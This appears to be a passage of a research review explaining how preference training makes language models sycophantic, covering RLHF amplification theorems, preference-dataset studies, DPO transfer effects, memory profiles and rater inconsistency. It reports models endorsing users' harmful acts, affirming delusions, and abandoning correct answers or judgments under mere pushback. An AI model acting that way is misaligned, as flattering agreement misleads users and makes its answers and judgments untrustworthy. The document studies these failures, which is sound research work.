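GPT-5 endorsed harmful acts much less often than the older model, which fits OpenAI's claim of progress. On everyday advice it took a clear side twice as often, and when it did, it sided with the user just as reliably. A developer could truthfully report a large improvement by citing only the results on harmful acts, although the table shows none on everyday advice. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o, which was less effusive than the version it replaced. But the older model in this table, a GPT-4o version from five months before, had already approved of nearly everyone's behaviour whenever it expressed an opinion.

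Instructions can reduce some kinds of agreement. Lee reports that Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech tested eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with delusional users. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs to please the user cut the replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and also having the model check its own answer cut them by 77%. No real patients took part, and the researchers do not claim that the method prevents harm.

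Sycophancy is easier to avoid when a user describes a delusion than when they describe a quarrel, because the model can usually tell that the delusion is false. Cheng told Redwood City Pulse that the much harder problem is to reduce sycophancy while keeping models useful to people. A chatbot told to find fault would have criticised the man at the Christmas dinner, but it would also have criticised someone who had done nothing wrong.

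## 2026: how a small bias in feedback becomes sycophancy, and where the bias comes from

Participants in Cheng's experiments and the raters whose choices Sharma and colleagues analysed only modestly preferred agreement, but ordinary assistants sided with users far more often than people did. Shapira and colleagues proved theorems showing how training can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. Later in 2026, other researchers traced agreement to sources that involve no human raters.

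### How training reweights a model's answers

RLHF, in its standard form, maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the original model. Take a single prompt. Let base(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the optimisation pressure. The model that does best on this objective gives answer y with probability

new(y) = base(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

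Z is the average of exp(βr) over the original model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any model, the objective equals (ln Z)/β minus 1/β times that model's KL divergence from "new". The first term is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is zero when the model matches "new" and positive otherwise, so "new" maximizes the objective.

In this idealised account, training invents no answers. It multiplies the probability of each answer the original model might already have given by the weight exp(βr), and then rescales. Now let g(y) measure some behaviour. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it does not. The trained model's average g is the original model's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g leaves

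change in average g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when answers with more of the behaviour tend to carry more weight. The theorem holds for any behaviour with a bounded score, whatever the source of the reward.

For a yes/no behaviour the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of the original answers that show the behaviour, m₁ their average weight, and m₀ the average weight of the other answers. Then

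change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, with Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Since p, 1 − p and Z are all positive, agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers carry more weight on average than correcting ones.

### A 60/40 preference under increasing pressure

Suppose again that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If every correcting answer scores 0 and every agreeing answer scores 0.405, a correcting answer has weight 1 and an agreeing one has weight exp(0.405β), which is 1.5^β. Suppose also that 30% of the original model's answers agree with the false claim.

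At β = 2, m₁ is 2.25 and Z is 0.3 × 2.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.375. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.25 / 1.375, or about 0.19, so the model now agrees 49% of the time. Other values of β give these results:

| β | Weight of an agreeing answer | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. At a β of about 3.1, the model agrees 60% of the time, which is how often raters prefer agreement. But the objective rewards high scores rather than matching the raters' proportions, so more pressure pushes the model's agreement above 60%.

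Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the original model is confident of the facts, so training has little to amplify. This protection weakens as the optimization pressure, β, increases. A model that initially agrees 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

The example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training algorithms only approximate the optimum. The table also can't show how far training has pushed any particular assistant, because β has no fixed scale: doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The largest simplification is that all agreeing answers get the same reward. Real rewards vary for many reasons, and answers with extreme rewards can change the result.

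When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

Under light training, then, only the gap between the two averages matters. Under heavier training, a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of the corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Agreement has the higher average, 1 to 0.1, so light training increases its share, from 30% to 33% at β = 0.3. By β = 1, the few excellent corrections have gained so much weight that agreement falls to 0.5%. The reverse can happen too, if a few flattering answers score exceptionally well.

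Choosing the best of N answers works differently, because only the ranking of the answers matters. Let U(y) be the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than y. The chance of selecting y is its original probability times N × U(y)^(N−1), so the change in a behaviour is N times its covariance with U^(N−1). In the 60/40 example, every agreeing answer outranks every correcting one, so the selected answer agrees unless all N answers are corrections. With N = 4, the rate of agreement is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A 51/49 preference would give the same result, as long as nothing else made the scores vary.

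### When raters' choices favour agreement

Training amplifies a gap in the reward but doesn't create one. To trace the gap to the raters, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. They measure the raters' bias as the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over all such pairs, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, this bias equals the gap between the average rewards, so light training increases agreement whenever the bias is positive.

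The bias can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the bias is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement. Once β passes about 0.1, however, agreement rises above its original level, because the terrible answers can lose only the weight they started with, while the others keep gaining.

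Real choices may not fit the formula, for instance if they are circular. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap is then at least the bias minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities and every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9, a 60/40 preference guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. With larger errors, the gap can be negative. In their counterexample with four possible answers, the raters' bias is 0.316 in favour of agreement but the fitted gap is −0.066.

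The theorems start from the probabilities of raters' choices, so they apply whether raters already had a preference or constructed one when asked. The theory is therefore compatible with the decision research but is not evidence for it.

Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be largest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

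### What public reward models favour

They did test whether existing reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's stance in half and to put factual accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

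The reward models scored agreeing answers higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts and favoured correction on the rest. Larger reward models were no better than smaller ones. Style may explain part of the preference for agreeing answers, because the instructions for writing them told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which would make it sound confident, and the comparison did not control for length or tone.

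The researchers next drew N answers to each prompt from a different model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward models had favoured it and fell on the others. The theorem predicts this, but the test is not demanding, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the answers. A version of the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the original.

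Agreement can rise on some prompts and fall on others while the average rate stays the same. Suppose the 60/40 preference favours agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the other 65%. At β = 5, agreement goes from 30% to 76% on the first group and from 30% to 5% on the second. The overall rate stays at 30%, so a developer who tracked only that rate would see no change. Something similar could explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

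### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward so that training cannot increase agreement with false claims. Of all the models that agree no more often than the original, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained model. There is exactly one, and developers would get it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim, where

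λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the 60/40 example, λ is 0.405 at every value of β, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. The model still agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training, because the method prevents agreement from increasing but does not reduce it.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so developers would use a single average value. They would also need to know which prompts contain a false claim and whether an answer agrees with it. Where they can reliably tell, they could reward correct answers directly. Where they can't, a model trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways that go undetected, such as selective framing. The researchers did not test their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who estimated agreement from a model's internal activations and subtracted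 it from the reward. This reduced sycophancy when they used the adjusted reward to pick the best of N answers.

### A weak preference in three datasets

If the theory explains sycophancy in real assistants, human preference data should favour agreement where users are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study by Himaghna Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, looked for this pattern in hh-rlhf, in votes from Chatbot Arena, and in Community Alignment, which collected judgments from people in five countries to capture differences in values. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated each answer on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge to explicit validation.

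| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, in points | Share more agreeable when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Among claims that deserved a challenge, the datasets disagreed:

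| Kind of claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

On invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured answers that validated the claim, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred answers that challenged it. The Meta researchers suggest that how people are asked may matter. Someone voting on a public website may pick the answer they enjoy, while a rater in a study about values may think harder about what is right. If so, this is another case of the procedure shaping the preference. But the three datasets also differ in their users, their topics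 and the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the procedure.

The effect of the stakes was also inconsistent. When a mistake would do the user more harm, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. Meta trains its own assistants and has an interest in whether preference data is to blame for sycophancy. Three of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best. A language model assigned the grades, although it agreed with a majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items, and two other automated graders found margins in the same direction. The margins also don't separate agreement from other qualities, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were better.

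An earlier result supports this. Cheng and her colleagues built ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how much models protect a user's desired self-image, and applied its measures to four preference datasets. According to the Meta researchers, preferred answers were significantly more sycophantic than rejected ones, but the differences were small.

### Whether the theory and the weak signal fit together

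These small margins are compatible with the claim that human feedback causes sycophancy, because in the theory even a small preference can produce a large rise in agreement. Excluding ties, the preferred answer in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena was the more agreeable one 59% of the time, almost exactly the 60/40 preference in the worked example. If a reward model learned only this preference, agreement would rise from 30% to about 47% at β = 2 and 72% at β = 5. For Community Alignment, the same calculation gives 34% and 41%.

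The theorem depends on what raters prefer when a user is wrong, but the overall margins include many users who were right. For invalid moral claims, the theory would predict that agreement rises a lot after training on Chatbot Arena votes, rises a little with hh-rlhf and falls slightly with Community Alignment.

A reward model could still learn to favour agreement with false claims, even if raters mostly reward agreement for good reasons. The theorems about raters assume a separate set of scores for each prompt, fitted with unlimited data, so raters' choices when a user is right don't affect prompts where a user is wrong. A real reward model is a single network that has to generalise across prompts. If raters repeatedly prefer agreement with true claims, the model may also score agreement with false ones highly, unless it can tell the two apart. The Meta researchers raise this possibility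 but did not train a model on any of the three datasets, so nobody has shown that it happens with that data.

The two results are therefore compatible. A weak average preference can produce strong sycophancy if training pressure is high enough, and so can a preference that is reasonable in the cases where raters express it. But compatibility is weaker evidence than the missing experiment would provide, which would train otherwise identical models on each dataset and check whether agreement with false claims rises in the order that the margins predict.

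### Judges that are not people

Shapira and colleagues see their result as supporting feedback from explicit rules or other models, which would not inherit raters' biases. The rest of the Meta study gives reason to doubt that this removes the problem. Developers now often have a language model score answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Without mentioning sycophancy, the researchers asked another model, Claude Opus, to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

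They trained Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 20 such rubrics, and on 20 opposite ones that told the judge to play down the same value. After 1,000 training steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, which fits the prediction that optimisation enlarges a bias in the reward.

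The 2.95 points overstate what such a rubric adds to ordinary training. With a neutral judge, the figure was 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points and suppressing them removed about 1. The researchers also chose the 20 values from more than 3,600 because a judge applying them was likely to favour sycophantic answers. When they chose 20 at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction to a judge can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

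In a related 2026 paper in *Nature*, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher concluded, according to the Meta researchers' summary, that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer may want only a friendlier tone, but if the training examples or the judge's rubric include going along with the user as part of warmth, the model will learn that too.

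### Agreement passed on through neutral data

Agreement can also spread when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. The developers trained it on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. In almost half the pairs, nobody judged the answers. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every winning answer, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every losing answer. GPT-4.1 selected the winners in most of the other pairs.

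Blank and colleagues tested whether models abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions when a user objects. OLMo 3 did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs in the DPO data involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 winning answers gave in wrongly. A language model that graded all the pairs found agreement in 5.9% of winning answers and 6.4% of losing ones.

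The data also do not meet the condition that Shapira and colleagues set for raters' bias. When only one of the two answers endorsed the user's premise, that answer won 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. Based on these comparisons, training on this dataset should have taught the model to correct people.

The explanation that Blank and colleagues give concerns the two models that wrote the answers. If one model writes all the winners and another all the losers, the reward that best explains the results is

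r(y) = ln(probability that the winning model writes y / probability that the losing model writes y)

Such a reward favours whatever the larger model does more often, including behaviours that never appear in the data. When faced with the objections in this test, Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers more than 20 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. To test the explanation, the researchers trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of abandoning correct answers accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. When Qwen3-0.6B wrote the winners and Qwen3-32B the losers, the trained model almost never gave in, but it also became worse at answering questions.

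The covariance theorem still applies here, because it holds regardless of where a reward comes from. But looking for raters who favour agreement does not reliably find the bias. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, and sycophancy did not fall. A random sample of 75,000 large-against-small pairs was enough to produce the full effect. Six other methods that learn from contrasts between winning and losing answers increased sycophancy about as much as DPO or more, whereas training on the winning answers alone produced less than half the increase.

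The kind of objection matters more than the headline figures suggest. The main results use 11 objections that don't propose another answer, such as "Are you sure?". Six more objections named a specific wrong answer:

| Model | Gave in when the user named no answer | Gave in when the user named a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the losers | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, which wrote the winners | 13.6% | 54.0% |
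| OLMo 3 before DPO | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |

By the second test, the small Qwen model is slightly more sycophantic than the large one, and DPO barely affected OLMo 3, which already gave in almost every time. Training may have taught the models to change an answer when challenged more than to agree with the user. Ye and colleagues warn that when researchers use one word for different behaviours, a remedy for one may not work on another. Similarly, the cause of one may not be the cause of another. Blank's team also trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

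They recommend taking the winning and losing answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, or from a large pool of models. When GPT-4.1 selected the answers from such a pool, the rate rose only to 21%.

### Agreement that comes from the user's profile

Many assistants keep notes about a user and place them before each new question. In the theory, these notes change the prompt and so the share of answers that agree, even with the same reward and no further training. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The Meta researchers measured the effect by testing 14 models from five developers, including Meta, on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user to invite the model's agreement.

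| What came before the user's message | Change in unwarranted agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of that user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long run of unrelated science and maths questions | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with a user, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Only the unrelated questions | −1.45 |

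A different person's profile made little difference, so the increase did not come simply from having a profile in the prompt. Conversation with a different person did raise agreement, which suggests that any personal talk has some effect. All 14 models agreed more when they had the right profile, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Without a profile, models already agreed much more often with users who signalled that they didn't want to be contradicted (34%) than with those who invited criticism (14%).

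The invented users had clear and consistent opinions, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be with real people. A Gemini model also graded the answers in this experiment, including its own. Shomik Jain and colleagues (2026) used real users' interactions instead. According to the Meta researchers, that study found that models often agreed more when they had a longer conversation history or a memory profile. Whether they also adopted the user's perspective depended on whether they could infer it.

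## 2025 and 2026: decision research is applied to the people who label data

Sycophancy can arise without human raters, but developers want models to learn from raters' judgments. Few projects that collected these judgments had checked whether a rater would give the same answer twice, or whether different wording would change the answer. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to run these checks, and some drew openly on the work of Slovic and Lichtenstein and on the choice-blindness experiments.

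### Raters who explained choices they had not made

Choice blindness extends to people who compare AI answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) hired 50 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, the public dataset of Anthropic's early comparisons. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed one answer, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked why they had chosen it. In four of the 20 trials, it was the answer they had rejected.

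Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let 91% pass, close to the 87% in the original experiment with faces. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how people came to link the planet Venus with the devil. The page then showed a different answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

What people wrote on the swapped trials complicates the 91%:

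| What the explanation described | Trials |
|---|---|
| The mistake itself ("This is not the answer I selected") | 18 (9%) |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The swapped answer | 42 (21%) |
| Nothing specific to either answer ("Good response. I like it") | 71 (35.5%) |

Only the 42 resemble the classic result. In 69 trials participants kept describing their real choice while looking at the other one, so they had probably not forgotten it. The vague explanations would suit any answer, as one might expect from people paid by the task. Nine participants who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that it doesn't matter whether a rater who didn't object was fooled, because the platform receives the same label either way.

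That argument fails for ordinary labelling, because a platform records the label when the rater clicks and nobody swaps anything afterwards. Even in this experiment, every participant chose before the swapped answer appeared, so a dataset of the 1,000 choices would contain no errors caused by the swap. The swap could corrupt labels only by changing later choices, as swaps did in experiments with faces, and Wu did not ask anyone to choose again. The sample is also small. The stated margin of error (86% to 94%) treats the 200 trials as independent, but 11 people made all 18 objections, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The page also hid the rejected answer, which many professional platforms keep on screen.

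The experiment shows that a fluent written reason is poor evidence of a considered preference, which matters to any developer who checks quality by asking raters to justify their choices. Another result, which involved no deception, is more worrying than the 91%. Participants' choices matched the existing labels in hh-rlhf only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But this figure doesn't distinguish people who waver from people who consistently disagree with the original raters.

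### AI judges under correction and pressure

Developers often use language models in place of raters, so Wu gave fifteen of them, mostly from 2024 and 2025, a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and gave its reasons. A scripted reply then calmly told the model it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

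Another script stated the model's choice correctly, but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. The median model then switched on 91.4% of pairs. This figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models, because a coding error mixed the two scripts for the others. The judges could therefore usually retrieve their original choices, but they still switched.

Models could easily retrieve their own reasons while those reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu cut the first reply to only "A" or "B", acceptance of the false account rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false account, although the paper's abstract presents a jump to over 50% as the general result.

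This experiment also differs from real labelling, because an automated judge normally reads a pair of answers and returns a verdict without anyone disputing it. Switching isn't always wrong, since a user's preference is relevant to which of two acceptable answers is better. But a judge that switches nine times in ten without being given an argument can't serve as an independent check on the user. This weakness would matter most when the conversation being judged already contains the user's opinion, as in tests of sycophancy.

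### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

In the last of these experiments, which involved no raters, Wu reversed a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in hh-rlhf and trained reward models on the result. Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. This gap halved with 16.3% of labels reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% reversed for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer scores higher, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

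Much of this follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters prefer one answer with probability P and someone reverses a random share s of the labels, the new probability P′ satisfies

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(P − ½)

Randomly reversing a quarter of the labels in the earlier examples, which had a 60/40 preference for agreement, lowers the agreeing answer's win rate to 55% and the fitted gap from 0.405 to 0.201. Accuracy doesn't reflect the smaller gap because it depends only on which answer wins, and the agreeing answer still does. Random reversals can't change the expected winner until they reach half of all labels.

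A uniformly smaller gap does little harm, because developers can make up for it with more optimisation pressure. Random errors also shrink raters' bias towards agreement along with everything else, so they are unlikely to cause sycophancy. The uneven damage is more serious. The smaller reward model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were reversed, and on 20% when 30% were reversed. Reversing 30% also raised the correlation between its scores and length from 0.16 to 0.29.

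Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. Raters probably waver most on close pairs, as in the first case, but a wavering rater reverses at most about half of them, and Wu reversed them all.

Serious errors in labels can go unnoticed. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the winner in nearly half of the examples. Whether raters' inconsistency does comparable damage depends on how often they would answer differently on another day.

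### The same choice on another day

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this for moral choices. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They made 60 choices in each of several sessions, up to three days apart. Six of the choices came back twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order.

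The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and least consistent when there was more to weigh on each side. People who considered more facts were also less consistent.

An instability of 20% is more than half the rate expected from random answers. Someone who tossed a coin each time would still have a "usual" answer over six to ten showings, and would depart from it only about 34% to 38% of the time. The range that Keswani and colleagues found also includes 16%, the rate at which instability alone would explain all the disagreement among the InstructGPT raters. However, choosing between patients is a different task from comparing answers, and nobody retested those raters. Only about a third of the people who passed the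 attention checks completed three sessions, and they were probably more careful than average, so the true rate may be higher.

### Four kinds of answer

Raters may waver for reasons that call for different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in two datasets that use 100-point scales. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. They sorted answers into four kinds:

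| Kind of answer | What it looks like in the data | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Repeat the item later | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | One person scored two wordings of the same dangerous request about a nuclear reactor 100 and 0 | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and treat the answer with caution |
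| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | One person scored a reply that merely repeated the question 47 and 1 | Change the order and look for scores that make no sense | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Similar scores at different times and in different wordings | It passes the other tests | Train on it, and represent real differences between people |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from Philip Converse's 1964 research on public opinion. When he asked people the same political questions months apart, many gave almost random answers. They answered to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

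None of these tests detects a rater who consistently misreads the task. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical, and each will pass every consistency check while rating a different quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions depend heavily on judgment. The researchers called an answer a non-attitude when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the item, so all 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges fell into that class. The 44 cases also include only answers that had changed, so they don't show how common each kind is. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also uncertain, at 20%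 of pairs in the main analysis and about 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool of similar items.

The evidence on wording is stronger but narrow. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Most of these gaps came from the two technical pairs, on reactors and on finding software weaknesses, and few came from a harmless pair about Goldman Sachs executives. People may be reacting to alarming words when they lack the knowledge to judge the request.

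### Does filtering remove noise or people?

In PluriHarms, dropping the unsteady raters, the obvious remedy, flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points, according to Ghafouri and colleagues' abstract.

The appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To compare verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% may combine these two sets of changes. Some verdicts would also change with a random half of the raters, but the researchers do not report how many.

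A bigger problem is that they measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, compared with how widely that person's scores varied in general. They did not measure whether a person gave the same prompt the same score twice. A man might give every request about privacy a 90, while a woman gives them 20, 50 or 90 according to how serious each one is. If their scores vary equally overall, she counts as less consistent, even if she would give each request the same score again next month.

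Raters who were less consistent by this measure also judged content less harmful (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating). Ghafouri and colleagues think unsteady answers make the average more permissive. An equally plausible explanation is that people who judge case by case are more lenient than people who condemn a whole subject. Showing the same people the same prompts again would do much to show which explanation is right. Age, politics, religion and personality explained almost none of the differences, so the filter does not single out a recognisable group, but it may still remove a point of view. A developer who used it on safety data would get a stricter model and might mistake the strictness for a sign of cleaner data. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

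Unsteady answers may also be worth keeping, since a preference that holds in 75% of contexts is still usable information, but only if the data cover a range of contexts. A rater might always pick A when it appears first and pick it half the time when it appears second. If the platform shuffles the order, A wins 75% of the time. If it always shows A first, A wins every time, and the fitted gap between A and B has no upper limit. Order is easy to shuffle, but instructions are harder to vary because a project usually gives all its raters the same ones, so their effect looks like part of the preference.

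### Raters under strain

A rater's mood is also part of the context. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and it raises their chance of choosing a validating answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, a 50/50 choice becomes 53/47 in favour of the validating answer, and the reward gap is 0.12. Under the theory of Shapira and colleagues, even this small gap would raise the share of validating answers from 30% to 44% at a β of 5.

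High agreement between raters would not rule this out if they share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group correlate at only 0.1. The 1,000 raters then provide about as much evidence as 48 independent people.

So far this hypothesis has no rater data behind it. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare answers. Testing the central prediction, that a taste for validation grows with exposure, requires individual work records that companies keep private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study that would analyse the emotional style of three versions of one open model, but they acknowledge that this can't show what the raters felt. If their hypothesis is right, repeating an item within a session would miss the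 problem, because the rater would be in the same state both times.

### Teaching people to answer as the formula expects

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change raters' answers to fit the formula that describes their preferences. The usual response to a poor fit is to improve the formula. Their participants compared clips of a vehicle that loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. One clip might show it collecting coins on a detour, and another might show it heading straight for the goal without arriving. A rater who adds up the points in each clip would prefer the detour, while one who judges the quality of the decisions would prefer the direct route. Raters who use different rules give a learning algorithm contradictory data.

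The researchers tried showing people the relevant totals, training them to apply one rule, and rewording the question. The first two methods brought answers close to the chosen rule, but rewording helped only for some rules in some settings. When trained participants had to apply a rule to a new game, one of the rules had no effect, possibly because the training had tired them out.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their training changes how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction is clear in a game with fixed points, but a conversation has no points to check against. If raters form their preferences while answering, teaching them how to answer may also teach them what to prefer. A formula that fits trained raters better is also no longer evidence about anyone else. Raters sometimes adjust their answers even without training. Hatgis-Kessell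 and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train a system overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted.

### New remedies and the old building code

Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues cite the building code for elicitation that Payne, Bettman and Schkade proposed in 1999, although both cite Slovic. Much of their advice nevertheless resembles that code and other guidance from the same period:

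| Advice from the 1990s | Proposal for raters | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Have people examine their objectives first (the building code) | Have raters state their criteria before choosing (Wu) | The code meant a person's own objectives, whereas developers usually supply the criteria |
| Find out what people think the question means (Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick) | Interview 10 to 20 raters about how they read the criteria (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Only the most expensive version of the new scheme includes this |
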